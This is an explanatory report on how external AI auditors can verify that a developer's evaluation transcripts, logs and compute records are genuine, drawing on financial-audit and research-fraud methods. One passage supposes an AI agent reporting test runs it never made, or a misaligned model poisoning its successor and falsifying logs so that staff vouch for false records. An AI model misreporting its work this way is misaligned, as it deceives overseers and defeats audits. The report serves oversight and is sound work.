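# Verifying that data given to external AI auditors is authentic

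## What AI auditors are given and how it can be false

In an AI audit, people outside the company check whether a developer's AI systems and safety practices match what the developer says about them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union as signs of a move towards requiring audits and related assessments. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

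The auditor works largely from records that the company supplies, such as test scores, logs, minutes and files on past incidents. The auditor has to check that these records are real before judging what they mean, because even a careful analysis of an invented log is useless. Financial auditors and investigators of research fraud have worked on this problem for decades, but AI auditing is much younger. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on audits of integrated AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits it covers are concepts or proposals, and that more than half of the documents do not specify the auditor's role.

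Testing a model directly lets an outsider answer some questions without the company's records, but not all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. For example, to check whether the company's monitoring covered all its internal uses last March, an auditor needs the logs from that month, which the company keeps.

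### The records and what rests on them

Evaluation results are the scores a model gets on tests of what it can do or how it behaves. Conclusions such as "this model gives no real help with a cyberattack" usually rest on them. The scores are based on transcripts, which are stored records of the inputs, outputs, reasoning and tool calls in each AI run. Auditors can use them to check whether a run that the developer scored as a refusal really was one. Training data supports claims about what the model has learned from, such as the claim that it had not already seen the test questions.

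Compute logs list which jobs ran on which machines and for how long, so the company's claim that it has disclosed all its large models depends on them. Incident files show how often systems misbehaved and what staff did about it. Minutes and other governance records are the evidence that someone with the authority to stop a release looked at the results beforehand.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and it interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot repeat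 a test on a model that the company has not released, so the finding depends heavily on the scores Anthropic supplied. Readers of the published version can check even less, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Authentic data can still be weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how people at the company use its models, none of which is public in full. METR (2026) judged in May that the survey results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the survey was framed. Testing whether the answers were authentic would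 not have helped, because the objection was to how much even genuine answers could show.

### An invented delivery of records

This invented example illustrates the faults and the checks. A developer wants to show that its new model refuses dangerous requests. It runs a refusal test with 40 prompts, each asking for help with something harmful, and gives the model each prompt 50 times because a language model's answers vary from run to run. The auditor receives 2,000 transcripts. Each includes a run number, the model version, start and end times, a token count (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes) and a score of "refused" or "complied". A summary table gives the refusal rate for each prompt and for the whole test, in which the model refused 1,980 times out of 2,000, or 99%.

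There are at least five ways in which that 99% could mislead.

*Invention.* The developer ran each prompt ten times and had a language model write the other 1,600 transcripts in the same style. Those 1,600 are fabrications in the strict sense, because they record runs that did not happen.

*Alteration.* All 2,000 runs took place, but the model complied in 120 of them. Someone changed 100 of those scores to "refused", which raised the reported refusal rate from 94% to 99%.

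*Selective supply.* The developer altered no files, but ran each prompt 200 times and handed over only the 50 best runs. A model that refuses only one request in four would yield about 50 refusals per prompt, enough for a table of nearly perfect refusal rates.

*Omission.* The developer leaves out a whole body of records, rather than picking favourable items from within one as in selective supply. For example, the developer also tested the model on the 40 prompts in a second language, where it did badly, and never mentioned that test.

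A test can be staged even when the runs are real and the files are complete and unaltered. For example, the developer might put a strict filter in front of the model for the week of the test, while customers use a version without it.

Real cases may not fit these categories neatly. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who receives one query and reports the model's response to a different one, so the response is genuine but the record linking it to the query is false. They trained 1,500 small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) to stand in for the audited model. They then trained a second network to tell honest responses from switched ones, varying its size, the number of queries it had and how much of the classifier's internals it could see. Access to the internals was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped the most, presumably because they keep the clearest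 trace of what the model was given. These were toy models, the experimenters knew which responses had been switched, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to a large developer's records. Still, it suggests that an auditor who sees only final answers would struggle to notice a switch.

### Who might falsify, and who might just be wrong

Falsified data is hardest to catch when the company's management is behind it, because management controls the job scheduler, the clocks and the internal accounts as well as the transcripts, and can make them all agree. An employee who falsifies data to meet a deadline usually controls less. For example, an engineer may be able to rewrite the scores but have no access to the logs that another team keeps.

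The third candidate is an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step work by itself. If a developer has an agent run the tests and write up the results, the agent could report runs it never made. Apollo Research raises the possibility that a misaligned model inside a company might try to poison its own successor. A model with that much access could presumably falsify a log too, although Apollo Research does not report this. This case is awkward for an auditor because the company would also be deceived. Its staff would vouch for the false records in good faith, so interviewing them would not expose the problem.

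Honest mistakes can produce many of the same discrepancies as deliberate falsification. A script that restarts failed jobs may reuse their run numbers. Two servers may keep time in different zones, so that a run seems to end before it began. Someone may have repeated a dozen runs the day after compiling the summary table. A company that loosens a filter after an honest test will have records that no longer match its system, just as it would if it had staged the test. A check can establish that a score and a transcript disagree, but it provides little evidence of whether anyone intended this, so an auditor who finds a mismatch has reason to ask the company about it but not yet to accuse it of deception.

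### Authenticity, integrity, completeness and three families of checks

A record is authentic when the stated system or person produced it at the stated time. It has integrity when nobody has changed it since. The delivery as a whole is complete when the supplier has left out nothing relevant.

The 1,600 invented transcripts lack authenticity, and the 100 changed scores lack integrity even though their transcripts are authentic. Selective supply and omission affect only completeness, because every file the auditor opens is real and unaltered. Data from the staged test can be authentic, unaltered and complete, provided that the files contain no false statement about the filter. But the results of that test don't support conclusions about the product, so an auditor who proves every transcript genuine may still learn very little about the model that people use.

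One of the three kinds of test available is the *referential check*, which tests whether the things a record points to exist and match it. For example, a record of run number 1,412 should match a job in the developer's scheduler, on a machine that was in service that day, using a version of the code that is still in the repository. The check's reliability depends on how independent the keeper of this supporting evidence is from the developer, so a cloud provider's invoice is stronger evidence than the developer's own spreadsheet. For this check, auditors rely on provenance, the documented history of where a record came from and who has held it.

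A *consistency check* uses only the supplied data and tests whether its numbers, times and patterns can all be true together. For example, the scores in the 2,000 files should add up to the figures in the summary table, and a long answer should not have a tiny token count.

A *reference-database check* compares the supplied data with an independent collection of items or statistics whose origin is known. For example, the auditor might collect responses from the same model version through its public interface and check whether the supplied transcripts resemble them.

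These families of checks catch different faults. A consistency check will often miss selective supply, because each transcript is a real run of the real model. The auditor can spot it immediately, however, if the scheduler lists 8,000 jobs and only 2,000 files were delivered. The unmentioned test in a second language leaves no trace in the delivery, so the auditor can learn of it only from something outside the delivery, such as a bill or an employee's remark. Comparison with the public product is the most likely way to expose the staged test.

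All three tests can also produce false positives, wrongly flagging a genuine record or dataset as fabricated. These errors matter more than usual in this field because evaluators already face what NPR calls a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess, and an evaluator that makes a wrong accusation could lose access.

### The AI Assurance Levels

An auditor can carry out only those of these checks that the company's data access allows. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a January 2026 scheme, grade audits by what the company lets the auditor see. The scheme's lead author is Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank for AI auditing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scheme's scope from the second level upward as the most expansive its authors know of in the literature.

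In the table, an auditor with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, one with gray-box access also sees some of its internals, and one with white-box access sees all of them. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The costs are the scheme's rough estimates and are very uncertain.

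| Level | Length and cost | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several model versions, with reasoning and output probabilities; some internal documents; written statements from staff | The auditor's own private tests; limited red-teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Achievable now, with early pilots done |
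| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; samples of training and test logs; compute records; safety cases; incident information; part of the training data | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; deeper red-teaming; statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; detailed logs with cryptographic provenance; authority to examine anything and interview all relevant staff | Continuous automated monitoring; searches for undisclosed training; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
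| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; weights, training data and deployment settings; physical sites at short notice | Hardware attestation; destructive tests of sample chips; unannounced inspections; several independent teams; bounties for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An attestation is a statement vouching for a fact, but the term means different things in this table. At AAL-1 it is a written statement from people about how they trained the model, and at AAL-4 it is a signed statement from hardware about what a chip ran.

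Each level assumes a different degree of honesty from the company, and this is the difference that matters for the authenticity of records. An auditor at AAL-1 takes the company's statements largely at face value. Such an audit can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between policy and documents, but according to the scheme it cannot detect any intentional concealment. In the invented case, an AAL-1 auditor could give the model the same 40 prompts and see whether it refuses. This would test the developer's conclusion for the version now available, but not whether the 2,000 transcripts are real, which matters if they concern an earlier version or a setting the auditor cannot reproduce.

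AAL-2 only partly solves this problem. Its auditors base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence and use company statements as a guide to where to look. This should catch negligence, cherry-picked results and differences between policy and practice in the areas the auditor examines. But much of the direct evidence consists of logs that the company keeps and samples that it provides, and the scheme explicitly requires auditors at this level to assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-2 audits therefore can't be relied on to detect sophisticated fraud or long-running concealment.

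An auditor who repeats only a sample of the prompts can miss false results outside that sample. Suppose the developer falsified the results for 5 of the 40 prompts and the auditor repeats 4 prompts chosen at random. Even if repeating a prompt always exposes a false result, the chance that the auditor finds none is (35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 57%.

AAL-3 is the first level meant to catch deliberate deception. An auditor at this level should detect most concealment and any material misrepresentation, and should find large undisclosed training runs if the accounting for compute is good enough. This still assumes that the monitoring equipment works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A company that has compromised the monitoring, or several parties acting together, could avoid detection. AAL-4 is meant to catch even a well-funded party that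 exploits every chance to cheat, the kind of adversary arms-control inspectors have to plan for. The only gaps it leaves are meant to be evasion techniques that its designers have never thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

The scheme adapts graded assurance from financial auditing and other industries, and its top level from arms control. Its claims about what each level detects are expert judgements, not supported by detection rates from trials on AI developers' records.

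### Has any audit reached the second level?

No auditor appears to have publicly claimed AAL-2 or higher by early November 2026, although the scheme included a forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. The outside investigation of OpenAI's transcripts in August lasted six days, which is shorter than even an AAL-1 audit is expected to take.

Of the recent engagements, METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, with a similar length, interviews and a similar range of internal data. But it dealt with a few questions about the pace of research, while AAL-2 calls for a broad review of the company's practices, including repeating some of the company's tests and confirming that the audited model is the one in use.

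METR used one technique that the scheme lists among safeguards for the highest levels, comparing public with private documents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report and on other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Such a comparison can expose a slanted public account, but it is a weaker test of the private version, because Anthropic wrote both.

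While that assessment was under way, Anthropic was setting up a separate arrangement for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access", and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the three tiers into which the company sorts its evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, and six of its researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, so on paper even this arrangement falls short of AAL-3. Unlike the AALs, the tiers grade what an evaluator may see and publish, and an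 evaluator can see a great deal without having tested whether any of it is genuine.

The existing minimum standard for evaluators is AEF-1, a voluntary checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets conditions for access to AI systems, data and documentation. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, it does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator could therefore meet AEF-1 in full and still be unable to check whether the code version named in a transcript exists.

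In October 2025, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for which Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. METR said at the time that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review, and that it expected verification to become more important.

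## Tracing records to independent sources, as financial auditors do

An auditor can check a record by looking for traces of the same event in someone else's files. For example, a financial auditor who finds €10 million of cash in a company's books can ask the bank whether the money is there. In a referential check like this one, the auditor lists everything the record points to, obtains each item from a source that the record's supplier does not control, and compares the items with the record.

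Most of the difficulty is in the third step. If the company provides both a transcript and the evidence for it, a match shows only that whoever prepared them was consistent. Financial auditors have long experience with this step, including both successes and failures. Nobody appears to have measured how well the method works on AI developers' records.

### From record to source, and from source to record

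Going from the record to the source tests existence, meaning whether the recorded event happened. In the hypothetical refusal test, the auditor would pick some of the 2,000 transcripts and look for the job that produced each one. A transcript that a language model made up should have no matching job. But this direction cannot reveal omissions, because the auditor chooses only from what the developer supplied. If the developer ran the test 8,000 times and delivered the best 2,000 transcripts, all 2,000 would pass.

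To check completeness, the auditor works in the opposite direction, from the source to the record, by picking jobs from the scheduler and looking for the transcript of each. In the 8,000-run case, three out of four jobs would have no transcript, so an auditor who picked five at random would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one without a transcript.

This works only if the list of jobs is complete. Financial auditors have the same problem with journal entries, the individual postings in a company's ledger. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international standard on fraud in financial audits, requires them to obtain evidence that they have all the entries, not just the ones the company chose to export. An AI auditor would similarly need an outside figure, such as one from a bill, to compare with the length of the job list.

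### Following one transcript

Suppose the transcript of run 1,412 gives a start time of 14:03 on 6 March, a duration of 30 seconds and the name of a model version. The auditor could trace the transcript to five other sources.

| What the transcript points to | What should match | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the job scheduler | Run number, times, machine and the account that started the job | The developer |
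| Model version | A stored model with that name, finished before 6 March | The developer |
| Code commit (a saved version of the test software) | A version that contains this prompt and scoring rule and predates the run | The developer, though an outside company may host it |
| Cloud bill | Enough machine time on that date to cover the test | The cloud provider, if the auditor gets the bill from it directly |
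| Staff member | A person who remembers starting the test and can explain how | The developer, as employer |

The scheduler gives the most specific match, but an administrator at the developer could add an entry for a run that never happened. The auditor should at least search the live system rather than accept an exported file, which anyone can edit.

The model version and the code commit are weaker evidence. An auditor can confirm that the right model exists by finding it in storage, but this doesn't show that the model produced this transcript. A developer can backdate a commit, because the date comes from the computer that made it. If another company hosts the code, that company's log of when the commit arrived is harder for the developer to falsify.

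The cloud bill is the only item on the list that originates outside the developer. It has no entry for run 1,412, but an auditor can use it to check the delivery as a whole. At 30 seconds each on one machine, 2,000 runs need about 17 machine-hours. If the developer made only 400 runs and invented the rest, the bill would show a little over 3 hours. If it made 8,000 and hid most of them, the bill would show about 67. This assumes that the developer ran the test on a separately billed account. For a company that uses thousands of machine-hours a day, a difference of 13 or 50 hours would be too small to notice in a combined bill, and a company with its own data centre may have no such bill.

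Even the cloud provider may not be fully independent, since some of the largest AI developers buy computing power from companies that have invested in them. The IAASB warns financial auditors that customers, suppliers and service providers may collude with people inside a company to create fictitious transactions. Still, the developer would need someone at another company to help falsify the bill, which is much riskier than editing its own scheduler's records.

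Interviews are most useful when the auditor speaks to people separately. ISA 240 (Revised) treats inconsistent answers as a concern, whether they come from different groups, such as managers and internal auditors, or from individuals within one group. But interviews would not help if an AI agent had deceived the staff too.

The four sources inside the developer are still worth checking because a lone employee is unlikely to control all of them, although senior management probably does.

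### How many records to trace

Following 2,000 transcripts to five sources each would take too long, so the auditor traces a sample. Let *f* be the share of the supplied records that are fabricated, *q* the chance that tracing a fabricated record exposes it, and *n* the number of records traced. A record drawn at random is an exposed fake with probability *fq*, so it passes with probability 1 − *fq*. All *n* records pass with probability (1 − *fq*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one fake is therefore

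1 − (1 − *fq*)^*n*

| Share fabricated (*f*) | Chance of exposure (*q*) | Sample of 60 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1 | 45% | 95% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 26% | 78% |
| Any | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The formula treats the sample as small compared with the delivery. For 60 transcripts out of 2,000, the true chances are slightly higher.

Large-scale invention is easy to catch if *q* is high. With 1,600 fakes among 2,000 transcripts, tracing just two gives a 96% chance of finding at least one fake. But a developer may not need many fakes. If the model complied with 40 of the 2,000 requests and the developer replaced 20 of those transcripts with invented refusals, the reported compliance rate would fall from 2% to 1%. Only 1% of the transcripts would be fake, and tracing 60 would probably miss them all. Tracing 100, the number of messages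 METR traced in OpenAI's records in 2026, would give a 63% chance of finding at least one if the sample were random and *q* were 1.

The auditor can choose *n*, the number of records to trace, but usually has to guess *q*, the probability that tracing a fabricated record will expose it. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on that guess. If *q* is close to 1 and 60 traced transcripts all match their sources, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the delivery is fabricated. If the developer controls every source and has prepared all of them, *q* is zero, and even tracing the entire delivery would expose no fabrication.

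The formula also assumes that each fake has an independent chance of being exposed, which seems unlikely when one person made them all. Suppose the forger is equally likely to have added matching scheduler entries for every fake or for none. With 5% of transcripts fabricated and a sample of 60, the chance of detection is then about 48%, rather than the 78% the formula gives. Tracing more transcripts to the same scheduler cannot raise it above 50%, so the auditor would do better to find another source.

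The auditor also needs to pick the sample and keep it secret, because a developer that chooses the 60 transcripts can choose ones that will pass, and one that learns the selection in advance can alter any that would fail. For much the same reason, ISA 240 (Revised) requires financial auditors to make their choice of procedures partly unpredictable.

Genuine records can also lack a match in an independent source. If 2% of the real transcripts are missing their scheduler entries because of a software fault, an auditor who traces 60 transcripts has about a 70% chance of finding at least one mismatch. After the first mismatch, the auditor should check the company's explanation against another source and probably enlarge the sample.

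### Parmalat and Wirecard

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group with 36,000 employees, collapsed in December 2003, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued it the same month. According to the SEC's *Complaint*, Bonlat, a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, claimed to hold €3.95 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2002 in an account at Bank of America in New York, but the account did not exist.

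Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton, apparently did a referential check. Bonlat told the firm about three accounts at Bank of America and authorised it to verify them. Grant Thornton reportedly prepared a request, but according to American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal*, it is unclear whether the firm sent the request itself or let the Parmalat unit post it. A reply on the bank's stationery, dated 6 March 2003, confirmed the accounts. The reply was forged, and the auditor relied on it to certify Bonlat's 2002 accounts.

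The SEC's *First Amended Complaint* reports that Parmalat's former finance chief, Fausto Tonna, admitted that Bonlat's assets were entirely invented and that its books and bank statements were also fabricated. An auditor who compared the statements with the books could have found that they matched perfectly.

Doubts about Parmalat began with investors, who by early 2001 were asking why a company with so much cash kept borrowing. The company replied in writing that it held the cash "for several reasons". In November 2003 the group's auditor refused to sign the half-year accounts, partly because it could not verify €500 million supposedly in a Cayman Islands hedge fund. Parmalat then missed a €150 million bond payment. On 9 December a senior executive, Stefano Tanzi, told a New York advisory firm that the cash was not there.

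On 17 December, Grant Thornton asked Bank of America about the account. The bank replied the same day, saying that Bonlat had no account there, according to *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*. The auditor could therefore have settled the matter in a day, nine months earlier, by sending the question itself and making sure that the answer came from the bank. Parmalat filed for bankruptcy a week after the bank's reply. The SEC put Parmalat's net worth at about minus €11.2 billion, against a reported €2.1 billion. Parmalat settled the SEC's case the following July and accepted a permanent injunction (SEC, 2004).

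Wirecard, a German payments company, failed in a similar way in June 2020. It had reported holding €1.9 billion in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Its auditor, EY, could not confirm the balances and declined to sign the 2019 accounts. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents recording the deposits were false. Wirecard then conceded that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later.

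The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY, which had signed Wirecard's accounts in earlier years, had for three years not asked a Singapore bank directly about large sums Wirecard claimed to hold there, and had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who supposedly looked after the money. The trustee was a separate party on paper, but only the bank could confirm what was in the account. An AI auditor would be in the same position if a consultant forwarded a cloud provider's usage report, because even an independent consultant may have received the report from the developer.

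Both of these famous failures are good evidence that a confirmation is worth little when the company under audit, or someone acting for it, can handle the reply. They don't show how often confirmation works, because there may be no scandal to study if a bank's answer exposes a false balance early, or if the prospect of the bank being asked deters someone from inventing one.

### What audit standards require of confirmations

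International and US standards now cover in some detail who handles the reply. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which auditors use in more than 130 jurisdictions. Under ISA 505, an auditor who uses external confirmation must control the process by deciding what to ask and whom, sending the request, and arranging for the reply to come directly to the auditor. If management refuses to let the auditor contact a third party, the auditor must look into the reasons and consider whether the refusal points to fraud.

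The IAASB is revising ISA 505. According to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), it will review a draft in December 2026 and, if it approves the draft, open a public consultation in February 2027. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives early 2028 as the target for the final version.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States. The new version of its confirmation standard, AS 2310 (PCAOB, 2023), covers financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Auditors must confirm cash held by third parties or directly access information about it that a knowledgeable outside source maintains. They must select the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies themselves. In some situations where confirmation produces no reliable evidence, the standard directs them to use other procedures.

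The new rules were partly a response to existing problems. In its notice on AS 2310, about twenty years after Parmalat, the SEC cited continuing inspection findings about auditors' use of confirmation, and enforcement cases in which auditors had failed to keep control of the process.

Direct access may be more useful for AI audits, because a cloud provider could give the auditor a read-only login to the developer's usage records. The auditor would need to be sure that the login led to the provider's real system and covered all the relevant accounts.

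### What auditors must do about doubtful documents

The standards are less demanding about documents in general. For years ISA 240 included a sentence allowing auditors to accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The IAASB removed it in the revision it approved in March 2025. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) reports that accounting firms worried people would read the deletion as a new duty to authenticate documents, while regulators wanted the board to go further and remove the same idea from ISA 200, which sets out an auditor's overall objectives.

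The revised standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's fact sheet *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025). It requires auditors to investigate if something leads them to believe that a document may not be authentic. They can question management, confirm the document with a third party, consult an expert or use software that tests authenticity. They are still not required to carry out procedures specifically designed to find fakes.

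ISA 240 (Revised) lists signs that could justify suspicion, and several would make sense for transcripts:

- serial numbers that are duplicated or out of sequence
- missing information that the auditor would expect to see
- a style unlike other documents from the same source
- an editing date later than the date on which the document was supposedly final

These signs mostly catch careless work. If a developer used a language model to write 1,600 transcripts in the right format, with sensible run numbers and dates, the transcripts might show none of these signs, and an auditor following ISA 240's approach would then have no reason to investigate. AI auditors should probably trace a random sample routinely rather than waiting for a document to look odd.

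In August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three standards, including ISA 500 on audit evidence, that may give the regulators more of what they wanted. According to a summary in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), auditors would have to evaluate, not merely consider, the reliability of information. Authenticity would be one of five attributes they might look at, along with accuracy, completeness, absence of bias and credibility. The proposals would also remove the wording about accepting documents as genuine from ISA 200.

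Even under these proposals, auditors would not have to consider the authenticity of every record. The IAASB aims to finish the changes in late 2027, and they would apply to periods beginning about 18 months after approval, so from roughly mid-2029.

### Documents made with AI

AI has made convincing false documents much easier to produce. Gould (2025), in *From dummy data to deepfakes*, describes asking ChatGPT for a photograph of a crumpled restaurant receipt, with a real restaurant's address and an itemised bill, which took about 20 seconds. He concludes that looking at an invoice may no longer be enough, and that auditors will increasingly need data directly from bank feeds, electronic invoicing systems or suppliers. Gould has a commercial interest in this advice because he works for a company that sells software for verifying financial information, but the Parmalat case supports it, since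 documents were forged there even without AI.

It is less clear how often companies give their auditors AI-made forgeries. In City AM's *AI-enhanced deception*, the head of the accounting firm MHA reports no widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data, although finance teams are using AI more to draft explanations and technical papers. Auditors might not notice the best forgeries, so his experience is weak evidence that forgeries are rare.

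Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the accountancy body ICAEW, suggests in the same article that auditors "may need to be present when key pieces of evidence are generated". For an AI audit, this could mean watching the developer run the refusal test and copying the transcripts as the system produces them. The auditor would then know those runs took place, but would learn nothing new about the tests the developer ran last March.

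### What an AI auditor could borrow

None of these accounting standards binds AI auditors, and some of their methods may work poorly for AI audits. For *The AI-Fraud Diamond*, Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik (2025) interviewed auditors from two Big Four firms about fraud in AI systems. They report that limited technical expertise and restricted access to internal systems hinder auditors, and argue that familiar warning signs, such as missing receipts, are hard to apply to AI. The paper mostly covers manipulated models and training data. It says little about false records given to auditors and does not test whether confirmation would work.

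The rule about controlling requests and replies seems easier to apply to AI audits. Before the audit begins, the developer could authorise its cloud provider to answer the auditor's questions. The auditor would find the provider's contact details independently, ask how many machine-hours the test account used in the week of the refusal test, and receive the answer directly. The auditor would have no outside party to ask about evidence that exists only inside the developer, such as the scheduler entry for run 1,412.

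## Testing records for internal consistency, as in research-fraud cases

An auditor can look for contradictions within the data a company delivers, even when nobody outside the company holds matching evidence. Some checks use arithmetic, such as looking for averages of whole numbers that are impossible for the stated number of values. Others use probability, such as looking for results that are more even than chance would normally make them. An arithmetic contradiction proves that something in the record is wrong, but not why. An improbable pattern is weaker evidence, because the auditor may be mistaken about what genuine data would look like.

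Researchers developed most of these checks to investigate suspect papers in psychology, biology and medicine. Nobody appears to have measured how accurate they are on AI developers' records, so their value there is a matter of judgement.

### Impossible averages

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) finds reported means that cannot occur. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A reported mean of 3.47 is therefore impossible.

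The same check applies to refusal rates. Suppose the summary table in the hypothetical refusal test gives a rate of 97.3% for one of the 40 prompts. With 50 runs per prompt, that would be 48.65 refusals, which is not a whole number. The nearest possible rates are 96% (48 refusals) and 98% (49 refusals), so either the table is wrong or the rate doesn't come from 50 runs.

The test is strongest when the number of runs is small and the table gives many decimal places. With 50 runs, only 51 of the 1,001 possible figures with one decimal place can occur, so a figure chosen at random has about a 5% chance of passing. If the table rounds to whole percentages, the chance rises to about 50%. The test is useless for the overall rate, because with 2,000 runs every figure with one decimal place is possible. An auditor should therefore ask for the unrounded rate for each prompt.

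A genuine rate can fail the consistency test if the auditor uses the wrong total. If 13 of the 50 runs crashed and the model refused in 36 of the other 37, the rate is 97.3%. The rate is also 97.3% if three graders scored all 50 runs and 146 of their 150 judgements recorded a refusal. The auditor can easily check both explanations by looking in the files for 13 crashed runs or three sets of scores.

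In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers, who devised the test, tried it on 260 recent psychology articles. They could apply it to 71, of which 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean and 16 appeared to contain several. Most GRIM failures are presumably due to typing errors, unreported missing answers and the like, rather than fraud. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues, 2019) cites surveys in which about 2% of researchers admit to ever having fabricated or falsified results, though the true figure is probably higher.

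GRIM is also easy to pass. A developer who invents 50 transcripts and uses a spreadsheet to calculate the rate will always get a rate that is possible for 50 transcripts. The test can expose a summary table that somebody edited by hand, but it can't detect invented transcripts.

### Impossible times and token counts

An auditor can use the times and token count in a transcript to work out how fast the model supposedly generated text. Suppose a transcript records 6,000 tokens in 12 seconds, or 500 tokens a second. The auditor times the same model on the same type of machine and never gets more than 80 tokens a second, so the run would have taken at least 75 seconds.

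If the auditor can't time the model, they can use the hardware's memory speed to estimate a rough limit on how fast it produces tokens. To produce each token, the machine normally has to read from memory all the weights (the numbers that make up the model) that it uses for that token. If those weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory can deliver 20,000 gigabytes a second, the machine can produce at most 200 tokens a second for one response. It can produce many responses at once, so the auditor should apply this limit to each response, not to the machine's total output.

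Some genuine runs will exceed the speed ceiling. Many systems use a small model to guess several tokens ahead and have the large model check them all in one pass, which can multiply the speed. A system may also return a stored answer almost instantly. Slow runs are much less suspicious than fast ones, because a run may have waited in a queue or for a tool to finish.

The recorded token count should also match the text. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, always splits the same text the same way, so the auditor can run it on each answer and compare the result with the recorded count. Differences of a few tokens are normal, because a model sometimes builds a word from different tokens than the tokenizer would produce. Large differences need an explanation, which may be innocent. For example, the recorded count may include hidden reasoning, or the developer may have since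 changed its tokenizer.

Finally, the runs' timestamps must be consistent with the hardware described in the records. The 2,000 runs need about 17 machine-hours, so if all their timestamps fall within one 8-hour night, at least three runs must have overlapped at some point. This contradicts the developer's records if they also describe a single machine that handles one run at a time.

A careful forger can pass all these checks by calculating every end time from the token count and a plausible speed, but it is harder to reproduce the way genuine speeds vary.

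### The colony counts

In *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data* (2013), Pitt and Hill looked for unnatural patterns in the notebooks of a research teaching specialist at a radiation biology laboratory. Pitt and Hill, one of whom belonged to the laboratory, compared his data with those of nine colleagues, who followed the same or similar procedures, and with data from three outside laboratories.

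The experiments measured how many hamster cells survived radiation. For each treatment, the researcher grew cells in three dishes and counted the colonies in each by hand after about a week. The specialist and his colleagues also used a Coulter counter, a machine that counts single cells as they pass through a narrow opening, and copied its readings from a display into their notebooks.

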